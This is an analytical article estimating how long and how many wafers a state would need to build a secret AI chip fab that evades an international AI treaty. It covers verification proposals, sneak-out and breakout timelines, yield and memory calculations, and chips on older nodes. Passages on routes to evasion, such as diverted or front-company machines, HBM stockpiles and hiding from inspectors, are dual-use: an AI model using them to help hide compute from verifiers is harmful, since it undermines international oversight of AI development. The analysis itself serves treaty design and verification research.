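# Building a secret AI chip factory: time, cost and breakout

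## What a secret chip fab is and why an agreement must reckon with one

A secret chip fab is a chip factory that a government hides from the inspectors of an international agreement. "Fab" is short for fabrication plant, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Secret fabs matter to the debate over whether states could limit artificial intelligence by treaty. The largest AI systems need thousands of specialised processors (AI chips), and several research groups have proposed that governments count these chips, keep them in known places and monitor how their owners use them. The count would be of little use if one party could make chips that were left out of it.

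No agreement of this kind exists, so nobody has had to hide a fab from treaty inspectors. Estimates of how long it would take to build one secretly have to draw on ordinary fabs, China's chip industry under American export controls, and past secret industrial projects.

Chips interest treaty drafters because they are physical and scarce. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a processor has to be made in a factory, kept somewhere and supplied with power. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from July 2025, argues on these grounds for building verification around hardware. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, chip manufacturing is starting to constrain AI companies, which want to add computing power faster than their supply chains allow.

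To count AI chips, inspectors start with the existing stock, add the chips that fabs produce and subtract those that owners retire. An AI chip typically stays in use for only a few years, so after a decade the count depends almost entirely on new production. Part of the starting stock is already missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 equals that of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor. A hidden stock of chips would also shrink as the chips aged, but a secret fab could keep replacing them.

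### Where the problem comes up

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI built with present methods as a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training AI systems with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and that ceiling. To verify compliance, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone from keeping more than about 16 H100s' worth of chips together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would apply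 even to small clusters.

One article of the draft deals with chip production. The scheme for tracking new chips relies on a narrow supply chain, in which one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues warn that such bottlenecks are more likely to ease the longer states wait, and they concede that the political will for their treaty is lacking.

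AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, covers similar ground as a scenario. In its central proposal, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. The group recommends Plan A but says it does not expect this to happen. Semafor's *View*, a commentary from the same week, compared the plan's sudden statesmanship to a fairy tale.

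Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments take joint control of new chip supply, locate existing chips, and move them into data centres that the other side may audit. Auditors in the fabs check that new chips also go to these data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that Plan A mainly regulates these specialised chips, which are very different from ordinary consumer hardware, and that hundreds of smaller chips would be a poor substitute for one H100 because of delays and memory limits.

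Astral Codex Ten says new supply is easy to control because only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or states that depend on one of the two. That is a fair description of existing factories, but it doesn't cover one that somebody builds later. A treaty would increase the reward for building one, because uncounted chips are worth most when everyone else's are monitored.

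*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the inspectors' work into two tasks. They must check that the uses of computing power a state declares, or reports itself, obey the rules. They must also check that there are no undeclared uses, by looking for hidden data centres and hidden collections of chips. By the same logic, a fab is declared if a state reports it to inspectors and undeclared if the state keeps it from them.

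Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three of them rely on security features inside the chips or on devices attached to them, and a chip from an undeclared fab would not need to have either. Finding the fab would therefore depend mostly on the other three: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues also distinguish cooperative methods, in which a state helps to prove its own compliance, from unilateral ones such as satellite imagery and espionage. They consider the difficulty of verifying a negative one of the field's persistent problems.

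An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), includes fab inspections and customs records among ten verification methods. It notes that a state can evade customs records simply by making the chips at home, because they then cross no border.

### From a blank wafer to an AI processor

How hard that evasion would be depends on what a fab does. An AI chip begins as a blank wafer of very pure crystalline silicon, usually 300 millimetres across and less than a millimetre thick. The wafer enters a cleanroom, where the air is heavily filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. There, a repeated cycle of steps builds up the circuit layer by layer.

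The cycle starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor over the whole wafer. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive lacquer. A lithography machine called a scanner then projects a shrunken image of a circuit pattern onto the lacquer, one small area at a time. A chemical bath washes away the lacquer where the light has changed it. Next, a reactive gas in the etching machine eats into the film wherever the lacquer is gone. Once the remaining lacquer is removed, the pattern is left in the film. Other machines implant atoms that alter how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and measure the result before the cycle repeats for the next layer.

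Making an advanced processor takes dozens of these rounds and many hundreds of steps, first to build the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) and then to add the metal wiring above them. The time from the first step to finished dies, which engineers call the cycle time, is commonly about three months.

The scanner largely determines how fine the patterns can be. Half the distance from one printed line to the next, the half-pitch, has a lower limit in a single exposure of roughly

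half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a factor for the quality of the process that cannot fall below 0.25. A DUV immersion scanner uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k₁ at about 0.27 it prints a half-pitch of some 38 nanometres. An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, and although the NA of the standard model is only 0.33, it gets down to about 13. A fab without EUV can still go finer than 38 nanometres if it splits one layer over several exposures and etches. It pays for this with extra steps, a longer cycle time and more chances of a flaw. Only one company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV scanners.

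Manufacturers name each generation of chipmaking process, or node, in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once measured a length on the chip but is now a label. A smaller number means denser transistors that do more work for the same energy. Nodes at 28 nm and older are called "mature". The H100 is made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm node. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei at about 7 nm.

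After the last layer of wiring, a tester presses fine probes onto each chip on the wafer, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. Each piece is a die, and the share of dies that work is the yield. Yield matters a great deal for AI chips because their dies are among the largest in production. Flaws land more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one.

To become an AI processor, a working die also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. That memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), a stack of memory dies with electrical connections running vertically through it. Separate fabs make HBM using a different process, and two or three companies dominate its production. In the packaging step, machines mount the processor die and several HBM stacks side by side on a finely wired base and enclose them as one unit. A state with a perfect hidden logic fab would therefore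 still need packaging lines and either a source of HBM or a stockpile of it built up beforehand.

AI chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. By that figure, a thousand 910Cs equal 600 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because two chips with equal arithmetic speed can differ in memory and in how well they work together in large numbers. Analysts measure a fab's size in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafer starts per month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025.

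### Three routes to uncounted chips

A state could build a new fab and equip it with domestically made machines, either its own designs or copies of foreign ones. Foreign suppliers and customs officers would then see no orders or shipments. But some of these machines are extremely hard to make. ASML and its partners spent decades developing EUV lithography before chipmakers could use it in volume production, and a state that relied on its own scanners might have to settle for an older node.

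It could also build a new fab around machines it bought or diverted. It might set some aside before the agreement took effect, order others through front companies, or write off equipment at a declared fab and move it. This saves years of development but leaves traces abroad, because a scanner's manufacturer knows where it delivered the machine and expects to supply parts and service for it.

China's experience under export controls suggests how machines can reach a restricted fab. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them, so that they in effect work as one fab. Regulators treat the buildings as separate, and only one is on the American list of restricted entities. A machine lawfully delivered to the other building could therefore serve the restricted production line. SemiAnalysis also reports that Huawei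 is building its own fabs, not all of which are under export controls. Foreign analysts already know about these sites, so while they show how machines might be supplied, they are weaker evidence on whether anyone could keep such a site hidden.

The remaining route is to leave the agreement and openly make AI chips in known fabs, without building a new one. A plant that makes smartphone processors on an advanced node already has most of the machines and skills needed to make AI processors. It would also need new masks (the plates that carry the circuit patterns), HBM and packaging. But other governments would learn of the change almost at once, and they would already know where the fabs are.

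A state could use more than one route. Its engineers could learn their trade and fix the flaws in a manufacturing process at a declared fab that makes permitted chips, then use the same process at a secret fab.

### Sneak-out, breakout and the time each takes

Arms-control specialists call open cheating "breakout" and secret cheating "sneak-out", terms that come from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A state breaks out when it uses its known enrichment plants to make bomb-grade uranium, and it sneaks out when it makes the uranium at a plant inspectors do not know about.

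For chips, sneak-out means that a state secretly builds up forbidden capacity while still a party to the agreement. Breakout means that it openly breaks or leaves the agreement and uses known facilities for the forbidden purpose. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the state has a militarily or strategically significant quantity of chips. One bomb's worth of material is a natural threshold for nuclear breakout, but computing power has no such unit, so any figure for breakout time depends on a judgement about how many chips are significant.

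Covert and overt violations call for different defences. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. They rely on other measures to deal with overt violations: export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, then diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and finally measures to disrupt the offender's AI development.

The time that either course would take follows from one sum:

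time to a significant stock = (build + equip + staff + raise yield − overlaps) + accumulate

"Build" covers the site, the shell and the cleanroom. "Equip" is the time to obtain and install the machines, "staff" is the time to assemble and train the engineers, and "raise yield" is the time they take, in months, to bring the share of working dies up to a useful level. Some of this work can happen at once, such as recruiting during construction, so the overlaps are subtracted from the total. "Accumulate" is the desired stock divided by the monthly output of finished processors.

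To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that building a fab takes 24 months, equipping it 12, staffing it 18 and raising its yield another 18. That makes 72 months, but if 24 of them overlap, the fab reaches full production after 48. Making 100,000 H100-equivalents at 5,000 a month would take another 20 months, bringing the total to 68. A fab half that size would need 40 months of production to make the same stock, but a cheater might still prefer it because a smaller plant needs fewer machines and people and is easier to hide.

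The longest term depends on the route. With home-made machines, it can be "equip", because that includes developing the machines. Using diverted machines shortens that term but gives foreign intelligence more to find. In a breakout, the terms inside the brackets shrink to the time needed to convert existing production lines. No new AI chips appear during the first cycle time of about three months, and most of the wait is the accumulation that follows.

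A state planning a sneak-out must compare the total time with the detection lag, which is the time from the start of the secret project to its discovery by another state. A fab that needs 68 months to deliver its stock of chips is of little use to a government whose rivals find it after 40. A state that breaks out has given up secrecy, so the comparison is with how long other states take to agree on a response and carry it out.

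## How many wafers a large AI cluster needs

A fab's capacity is measured in wafers, but a treaty would be based on processor counts, so estimating how long a secret fab would take to accumulate a stock requires converting wafers into processors. The conversion starts with how many dies fit on a wafer and how many of them work.

### From wafers to working dies

Engineers call the complete dies on a wafer, working or not, gross dies. A common estimate of their number is

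gross dies = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. This gives too high a number, because a grid of rectangles on a round wafer leaves incomplete dies around the rim. The second term corrects for them by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

NVIDIA (2022) gives the area of the H100 die as 814 mm². Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by this figure gives 86.8 dies, and subtracting 23.4 for those lost at the edge leaves about 63 gross dies. The edge loss is more than a quarter of the total, compared with about 9 percent for dies of 100 mm².

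The exact number of dies per wafer also depends on the die's shape. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several formulas for dies per wafer with exact counts and gave coefficients that make them more accurate. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives a figure of 72 H100 dies per wafer. Using that figure would reduce every count of H100 wafers below by an eighth.

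The simplest formula for the share of dies that work is

yield = e^(−S × D₀)

where D₀ is the defect density, the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. If flaws land independently and at random, an average die has S × D₀ of them, and the formula gives the probability that a die has none. An H100 die covers 8.14 cm², so at 0.1 flaws per cm² it has 0.81 flaws on average. About 44 percent of the dies are then perfect, or 28 per wafer, and 100,000 processors need roughly 3,600 wafers.

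A density of 0.1 flaws per cm² is realistic for the best manufacturer. *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reported 0.10 to 0.11 for TSMC's 5 nm process in August 2020, when the process was making its first products. A less experienced fab would do worse, at least until its engineers found the causes of its flaws. At 0.2 flaws per cm², only 12 dies per wafer are perfect, and the same 100,000 processors take about 8,100 wafers. At 0.5, a wafer has about one perfect die, and the processors take 93,000 wafers.

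So five times the defect density means 26 times as many wafers. Cutress describes a defect density below 0.5 as usually good, which is true for small chips. At that density, a 100 mm² die, about the size of a smartphone processor, would still have a yield of 61 percent. But a process good enough for phone chips could be nearly useless for H100-sized dies.

Two papers offer a check on the simple yield formula. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on AI chips assembled from small dies, combines it with the gross-die formula and reports that the resulting cost estimate is 98 percent accurate for commercial processors. That test used a 296 mm² die. For a larger die of 510 mm² with 0.09 flaws per cm², *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) uses more elaborate models and calculates a yield of around 60 percent, while the simple formula gives 63 percent.

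The models diverge when flaws are common. Real flaws tend to cluster, and five flaws on one die spoil only that die, while five scattered flaws can spoil five. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a model of chip costs, allows for this with the formula

yield = (1 + S × D₀/c)^(−c)

in which a smaller c means more clustering. If c is 3, for example, 100,000 perfect H100 dies take 3,300 wafers at 0.1 flaws per cm², 5,800 at 0.2 and 21,000 at 0.5. The estimate for a good fab barely changes, but the one for a poor fab falls by more than three-quarters. The figure of 93,000 is best read as a pessimistic bound.

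Good dies still have to get through packaging and a final test. For a single large die, *Chiplet Actuary* multiplies the losses:

overall yield = wafer yield × die yield × packaging yield × test yield

Wafer yield is the share of wafers that reach the end of the line intact. As an invented example, suppose that wafer yield is 98 percent, that 98 percent of finished packages pass the test, and that the packaging machines place each part correctly 99 percent of the time. If a package has one processor die and five memory stacks, all six are placed correctly in 94 percent of packages. With these losses, 100,000 processors need about 4,000 wafers instead of 3,600. A failed package also wastes its memory stacks.

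Packaging losses can be much larger in a new line because each die has so many connections. *Wafer-scale Computing* cites university research in which more than 99.99 percent of individual connections succeeded. With over 2,000 connections per die, only 81 percent of dies bonded without a fault.

### Using flawed dies and smaller ones

Nvidia can sell some flawed dies, although the figures so far assume that one flaw ruins a die. The full H100 design has 144 identical processing units arranged in 72 pairs. Nvidia switches on only 66 pairs in the main version, so up to six can be faulty. A cheaper version uses 57 pairs, so Nvidia can also sell dies with more faulty pairs.

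A flaw outside the processing units is harder to work around. According to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems*, on-chip memory, registers and internal wiring make up about half of a chip, though designers can build spare parts into these too. If the H100 can tolerate flaws in only half of its area, the other 407 mm² must be perfect. A wafer then gives 42 usable dies instead of 28 at 0.1 flaws per cm², and eight instead of one at 0.5. If designers could make the whole die tolerate flaws, fewer than 2,000 wafers would be enough for 100,000 processors even at 0.5 flaws per cm².

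The other remedy is to divide the processor into smaller dies, or chiplets, and join them in the package. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, explores this for an 800 mm² chip, close to the largest die a standard scanner can print in one exposure (858 mm²). The manufacturer can test the chiplets before assembly and combine only those that work, so a flaw wastes only one small die. Without the test, a processor made of four chiplets would fail about as often as a single large die.

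The table compares these options for 100,000 processors of H100 size. It uses the two simple formulas and leaves out packaging losses.

| Design | Wafers at 0.1 flaws per cm² | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 814 mm² die, no flaws allowed | 3,600 | 8,100 | 93,000 |
| One 814 mm² die, flaws tolerated in half its area | 2,400 | 3,600 | 12,000 |
| Two 407 mm² dies | 2,100 | 3,200 | 11,000 |
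| Four 204 mm² dies | 1,600 | 2,000 | 3,700 |

A good fab saves about half its wafers by using four small dies, and a poor one saves 96 percent. A state that expected a high defect density would therefore have a strong reason to design its processor around small dies from the start. However, the connections between chiplets take up area and use power, which the table doesn't include, and each additional die is another chance for packaging to fail.

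### From 10,000 to a million H100s

The next table shows how many months fabs of three sizes would need to make the wafers for each cluster, again assuming the strictest case of one large die with no flaws allowed. Packaging losses would add roughly a tenth to these figures. The first wafers would also take about three months to pass through the fab.

| H100-equivalents | Flaws per cm² | Wafers | Months at 1,000 wafer starts a month | At 5,000 | At 20,000 |
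|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 360 | 0.4 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 810 | 0.8 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 9,300 | 9.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3,600 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 8,100 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 93,000 | 93 | 19 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 36,000 | 36 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 81,000 | 81 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 930,000 | 930 | 186 | 46 |

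At TSMC's defect density of about 0.1 flaws per cm², a line with 1,000 wafer starts a month would make enough chips for a cluster of 100,000 H100s in less than four months. At 0.5 flaws per cm², the same line would need almost eight years. Yield matters as much as size for a small secret fab, since even a fab with twenty times the capacity would take slightly longer at 0.5 flaws per cm² than the small one would at 0.1.

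These figures assume a process comparable to TSMC's 5 nm. A wafer from an older process gives less computing power.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI cluster, Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has the computing power of about 1.11 million H100s. The estimate is for early November 2026 and is reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 764,000 H100-equivalents after a revision on 28 October.

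Such estimates are uncertain. Musk's figures for Colossus 2, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, add up to 550,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI raised its figure for Abilene by 255,000 H100-equivalents when it counted another 100,800 Blackwell chips there, so it values each chip at about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, Musk's figures would put Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a quarter above the estimate iXBT reports.

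If all this computing power came from H100s, the site would need between 40,000 and 50,000 wafers at 28 perfect dies per wafer. It would need somewhat fewer for Blackwell chips. The B200, one of the first Blackwell chips, has about 1,600 mm² of silicon, twice as much as an H100, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems*. It has 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so each wafer provides nearly 30 percent more computing power with the same family of processes. A state with good chip designers could gain about as much without improving its fab.

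For a commercial manufacturer, 40,000 wafers is a modest order. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC can start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below, enough to cover the order in under a month, although SMIC's wafers would provide fewer H100-equivalents. A secret line starting 5,000 wafers a month would take eight months, and one starting 1,000 a month would take more than three years.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected manufacturers to make AI chips with a total area equal to 16 million H100 dies in 2026. At 28 good dies per wafer, that is about 48,000 wafers a month, so a secret line making 5,000 wafers a month would add roughly a tenth to the world's supply of AI logic. Dean's forecast has held up fairly well so far. He expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates sales of about 20 million by then.

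The largest AI cluster had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the largest cluster's size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the trend continued, it would grow about 35-fold during the 36 months in which a small line made its first million chips. An agreement that capped declared clusters would stop this growth, so a given stock of secret chips would keep its size relative to those clusters for longer.

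### The memory that goes with them

Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM in five stacks, according to NVIDIA, so 100,000 processors need 500,000 stacks. This estimate assumes that a 16-gigabyte stack contains eight memory dies of about 120 mm² each, and that 70 percent of the dies on a wafer end up in a working stack. The gross-die formula gives 528 dies per wafer, of which 370 are usable. Each processor needs 40 dies, so a memory wafer supplies about nine processors.

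On these assumptions, 10,000 processors need about 1,100 memory wafers, 100,000 need about 11,000 and a million need about 110,000. If 90 percent of dies were usable, 100,000 processors would need about 8,400 wafers, and if only 50 percent were usable, they would need about 15,000. These counts exclude the control die at the bottom of each stack, which would add around an eighth.

An H100 cluster therefore takes about three memory wafers for every logic wafer when the logic fab has a defect density of 0.1. The ratio changes with the quality of the logic process:

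memory wafers per logic wafer = good processors per logic wafer ÷ processors supplied per memory wafer

At 0.2 flaws per cm², the ratio of memory wafers to logic wafers is about 1.3. At 0.5 it is close to 0.1, because so few working processors are left to supply with memory. If the logic fab can use partly flawed dies at 0.1 flaws per cm², the ratio rises to 4.5. Memory is the limit whenever a state has fewer memory wafers than it needs at that ratio.

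A state with 1,000 logic wafer starts and 1,000 memory wafer starts a month would make about 1,100 good logic dies a month at a logic defect density of 0.5, and most of its memory would go unused. If its engineers cut the defect density to 0.1, the logic line would make 28,000 good dies a month, but the state would have enough memory for only about 9,000 of them. Further improvements in logic yield would not increase the number of usable chips until the state found more HBM.

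Dean expected HBM and packaging to limit commercial AI chip production through 2027, but expected logic wafers to be plentiful because AI chips had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in 2023. But by May 2026, logic wafers and memory were both in short supply, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

CNAS also reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. So a state that converted a DRAM factory to HBM would get a quarter to a third as many gigabytes from it, even if its engineers mastered the stacking.

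A stockpile of HBM stacks would avoid the need for a secret memory fab. Half a million stacks, laid side by side, would cover about 60 square metres, so a government could store them in one room. It could buy them before an agreement took effect, provided that sellers had that many to spare. However, the size of the stockpile would limit in advance how many processors the government could make, and production would stop when the stacks ran out, even if the logic fab was still working.

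The state could also put less memory on each processor. With three stacks per processor instead of five, the same stockpile would serve two-thirds more processors. The count of H100-equivalents would also rise by two-thirds, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* bases that measure on peak performance, which would not reflect the reduced memory. But the processors would hold less data and receive it more slowly. CNAS notes that the speed at which data moves through memory affects how well a chip runs finished AI models, so much of the added computing power could sit idle in that work.

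## What chips made on older processes can do

The wafer counts so far are based on a process as good as TSMC's 5 nm, which a secret fab probably wouldn't have. A state without EUV scanners would find 7 nm difficult and 5 nm even harder, and one with poorer machines might have to settle for 14 or 28 nm. A state could make AI processors at any of these nodes, but at the older ones it would need more processors and more electricity for the same amount of computing.

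An older node has larger transistors, so a given circuit takes up more silicon. *Defying Moore*, a study of AI chips on older processes in Communications of the ACM, estimates that a circuit designed for 5 nm would need 1.8 times the area at 7 nm and 5.3 times at 16 nm, which belongs to the same generation as 14 nm. The H100 die is already near the largest size a scanner can print, so most of the extra area has to go into extra chips.

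The same circuit would also draw about 1.4 times as much power at 7 nm as at 5 nm, and three times as much at 16 nm. The study doesn't cover 28 nm, so the estimates below assume that 28 nm has half the density of 16 nm and needs twice the energy. On that assumption, a circuit at 28 nm would take up 10.5 times the area and use six times the energy that it would at 5 nm.

Splitting the work among more chips also adds delay and uses more energy, because data that would have stayed inside one chip has to travel between several. According to The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025), communication within a chip may be a thousand times faster than between chips and use a hundredth of the energy.

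### Real processors, node by node

The table gives the makers' peak figures for AI arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. Numbers stored in 16 bits are more precise than those stored in 8, but most chips that handle both work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

| Processor | Node | Logic silicon (mm²) | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v1 (2015) | 28 nm | about 330 | – | 92 | 75 |
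| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 815 | 125 | – | 300 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 826 | 312 | 624 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 5 nm family | 814 | 989 | 1,979 | 700 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 7 nm | 1,330 | 800 | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (2026) | 7 nm class | 800 | – | 1,000 | 600 on a slower card |

The H100 does eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the V100 on the same area of silicon. It has only 3.8 times as many transistors, so the newer process explains perhaps half of the gain. The rest came from faster clocks, more power and a design that gives more of the chip to the matrix multiplications used in AI. The H100 is also more than three times as fast as the A100, with less than 1.5 times as many transistors. An engineer designing a chip for an older process today could use much of what Nvidia has learned since the V100.

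Comparing an 8-bit figure for one chip with a 16-bit figure for another also makes the first look twice as good as it is. At 8 bits, the H100 does about nine times as much work per square millimetre as Google's 28 nm TPU v1, but only 2.3 times as much per watt. The TPU v1 was less versatile, however. It worked with 8-bit whole numbers, which are precise enough to run many trained models but too coarse for ordinary training, and its memory was far too slow for today's large models.

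*Defying Moore* uses simulation to estimate how far better design could make up for an older process. Its 12 nm chip has an area of 830 mm² and a peak of 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost five times that of the V100. On a set of standard AI tasks, the simulated chip was on average 1.4 times as fast as an H100 at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them. However, it was slower than the H100 at training BERT, an early language model and the task in the set most like training a modern chatbot. The results are best treated as an optimistic bound, because nobody has built the chip and the comparison covers a single processor, which leaves out the overhead of connecting many.

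The same study explains why a better node helps less than peak figures suggest. It divides a task into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth (how fast data can move in and out of memory) and by delays, and calculates

speed-up = 1 / (b/s_b + c/s_c + l/s_l)

where b, c and l are the shares of time that the memory, arithmetic and delay parts take on the old chip, and each s is the factor by which a new chip speeds up that part. Memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the node, so s_b is 1. With shares of 26, 64 and 10 percent, which the study uses for language models, a move from 12 nm to 5 nm makes the whole task 2.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast arithmetic with no delays would make it only 3.8 times as fast, because the memory part would still take as long as before.

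The formula predicted that the A100 would be 2.3 times as fast as the V100 on BERT, and the measured figure was 2.1. It was less accurate for a recommendation system, where it predicted 1.8 and the measured figure was 1.2. For large training runs, its shares probably overstate the performance of chips made on older processes. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the American think tank IFP, says that arithmetic typically limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits running finished models.

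### What Huawei gets from SMIC

Huawei's chips are the best evidence of what a state can do at 7 nm without EUV. According to TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, the original Ascend 910 had a 456 mm² compute die made by a foreign manufacturer, TSMC, in a process that used EUV. SMIC made its successor, the 910B, which had a considerably larger die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

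The 910C joins two dies of about 665 mm² each. Estimates of its speed relative to the H100 differ. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* calls its peak of 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second about the same as an H100's, although the fastest version of the H100 reaches 989 trillion. IFP's comparison with the H200, which uses the same processor die as the H100, implies that the 910C is about 76 percent as fast. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* accepts the figure of 60 percent that DeepSeek's researchers reported, and adds that the H100 can double its speed by using 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not support. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, as Epoch AI notes, so the chip is weaker evidence of what SMIC can make than it appears.

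Huawei's Ascend 950 is a better test because Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC. It has two dies of about 400 mm², which Epoch AI thinks are smaller probably because of yield. Their total area is almost the same as one H100's, but the chip has half the H100's peak speed at 8 bits. The 910C also has half the H100's speed per square millimetre. Both Huawei chips are about 60 percent faster per square millimetre than the A100, which was made on the same generation of process but has an older, less specialised design. The 950 and 910C are quite different chips, and both are consistent with the estimate that 7 nm needs a little under twice the silicon of 5 nm for the same speed.

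These chips use more energy per operation than that estimate predicts. The Atlas 350, a card that carries the 950PR, draws 600 watts and does 1.56 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The 950PR runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4 bits. If the card does too, it uses 2.2 times as much energy per 8-bit operation as an H100, whereas the difference in node alone would make it 1.4 times as much.

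SMIC's process has improved, though more slowly than some analysts expected. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) forecast that SMIC's then-upcoming N+3 process would produce a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026. N+3 is now in production, and some of its metal lines are closer together than those in Intel's newest process. But *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) found that N+3's overall density only equals that of TSMC's N6, a refined version of 7 nm.

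Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT, a chip as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, in early 2027, about five years after Nvidia introduced the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* compares it with Nvidia's next processor, which should do almost nine times as much 4-bit arithmetic in training. That gap reflects differences in design, memory and silicon area as well as the manufacturing process.

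### 100,000 H100s' worth of computing at each node

The next table shows what it would take to match the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The upper rows are for an H100-like design made on older nodes with the same die size and clock speed. This assumption is fair for 12 nm, where the V100's clock was only about a sixth slower than the H100's, but generous for 28 nm. The lower rows are for real chips, with the TPU and the Ascend compared at 8 bits. All rows are based on 0.1 flaws per cm², with no flawed dies used. The power figures cover only the processors.

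| Processor | Processors needed | Wafers | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 5 nm family | 100,000 | 3,600 | 70 |
| H100-like design at 7 nm | 180,000 | 6,500 | 100 |
| H100-like design at 14 nm | 530,000 | 19,000 | 210 |
| H100-like design at 28 nm | 1,050,000 | 38,000 | 420 |
| Ascend 950PR on the Atlas 350 card | 250,000 | 5,300 | 150 |
| A100, 7 nm | 320,000 | 12,000 | 130 |
| V100, 12 nm | 790,000 | 28,000 | 240 |
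| TPU v1, 28 nm | 2,200,000 | 17,000 | 160 |

Using the simulated 12 nm chip would take 170,000 processors, 6,200 wafers and 59 megawatts. That is less power than the H100s would need, which is another reason to treat the simulated chip as a bound. The Ascend needs fewer wafers than the H100-like design at 7 nm because its smaller dies yield better.

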